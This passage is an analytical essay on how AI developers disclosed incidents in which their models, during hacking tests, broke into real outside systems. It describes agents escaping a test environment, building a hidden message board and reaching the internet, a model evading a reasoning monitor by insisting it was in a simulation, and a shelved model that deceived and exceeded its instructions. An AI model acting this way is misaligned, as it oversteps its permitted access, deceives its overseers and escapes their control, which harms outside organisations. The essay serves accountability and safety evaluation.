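The July document also noted that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been chance. The reruns support Anthropic's July warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

Anthropic says it made the early mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed was valuable because it let other developers check their own tests for the same fault. But Anthropic could have published the facts in July and waited to name a cause until it had done the experiments.

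OpenAI publishes weak claims too. In the same announcement, it said that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, based on "retrospective testing" for which it gave no figures. At launch it called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. AI companies have no agreed measure of alignment that could prove this wrong. OpenAI did have evidence for the narrower claim that Astra is better aligned than its last model. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That result doesn't show how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini.

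### Did the incidents contradict earlier claims?

Anthropic corrected its published count of its own incidents while preparing for an outside review by METR, before the review had started. It had reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 test runs, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in them in August while gathering files for METR's investigation. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

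The incidents show that Anthropic's system cards were incomplete, not that they were false. The cards had described milder versions of the same behaviour. In one business simulation, for instance, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated features and had no permitted solution. The cards would have read much the same whether or not the models were capable of such attacks, so readers could learn little from them on this point.

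The fourth incident also affects how to read an outside review. METR's confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 was later found to have broken into outside systems during a test in January, which nobody had noticed. METR was relying on public use of the finished model, so this doesn't contradict it, but a lack of known incidents is good evidence only if someone would have noticed them. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two it had managed to reach hadn't detected the break-ins. Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's disclosure, and then found all three within a day or so.

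OpenAI's account also got worse over time. On 21 July it disclosed that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported.

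The full report came out on 26 August, alongside an independent one from METR and Redwood Research. In a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise this. They rebuilt the affected server, which happened to wipe the message board, and hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back online and had built a new board.

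All these corrections made the problems look worse than the first account had. Two companies are a small sample, but the pattern has a plausible cause. A developer's first search finds the most obvious problems, and its first explanation comes from people who would like the problem to be small. The first account of an incident is therefore likely to understate it, and readers have reason to wait for later versions before deciding how serious it was.

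Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks, and its later tests mostly supported this. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents, and a second system, which blocks dangerous actions when Claude works on its own, would have stopped two of them. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

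### What shelving GPT-6.1 Astra adds

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

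Cancelling a product costs OpenAI more than praising its safety, so a cancellation gives readers more information, particularly about how often OpenAI would pass an unsafe model. Suppose a reader thinks OpenAI is equally likely to use the strict process described earlier, which passes 10% of unsafe models, or the lenient one, which passes 80%. A clean report on the next model would raise this reader's confidence that it is safe from 50% to 67%.

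Suppose OpenAI then publicly fails a model that was in fact unsafe. The strict process would fail such a model 90% of the time and the lenient one 20% of the time, so the reader should now be 82% confident that the process is strict. Because of that failure, a clean report on the next model would justify 80% confidence that the model is safe, instead of 67%.

The real effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to cancel. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and the day after the cancellation, Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, reported on a cheaper alternative from OpenAI. If such reasons would have led even a lenient developer to shelve the model 45% of the time, a clean report on the next model would justify 73% confidence.

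OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders can't tell whether it has shelved other models without saying so, or would have announced this one without the leak. Its reference to "the bar" also lacks most of the marks of a substantive claim, since the statement gave no limit, no measured rate of deception and no description of the tests. If OpenAI had published the limit and both models' results, readers could have seen whether GPT-6 Astra, which people were already using, had passed comfortably or only just.
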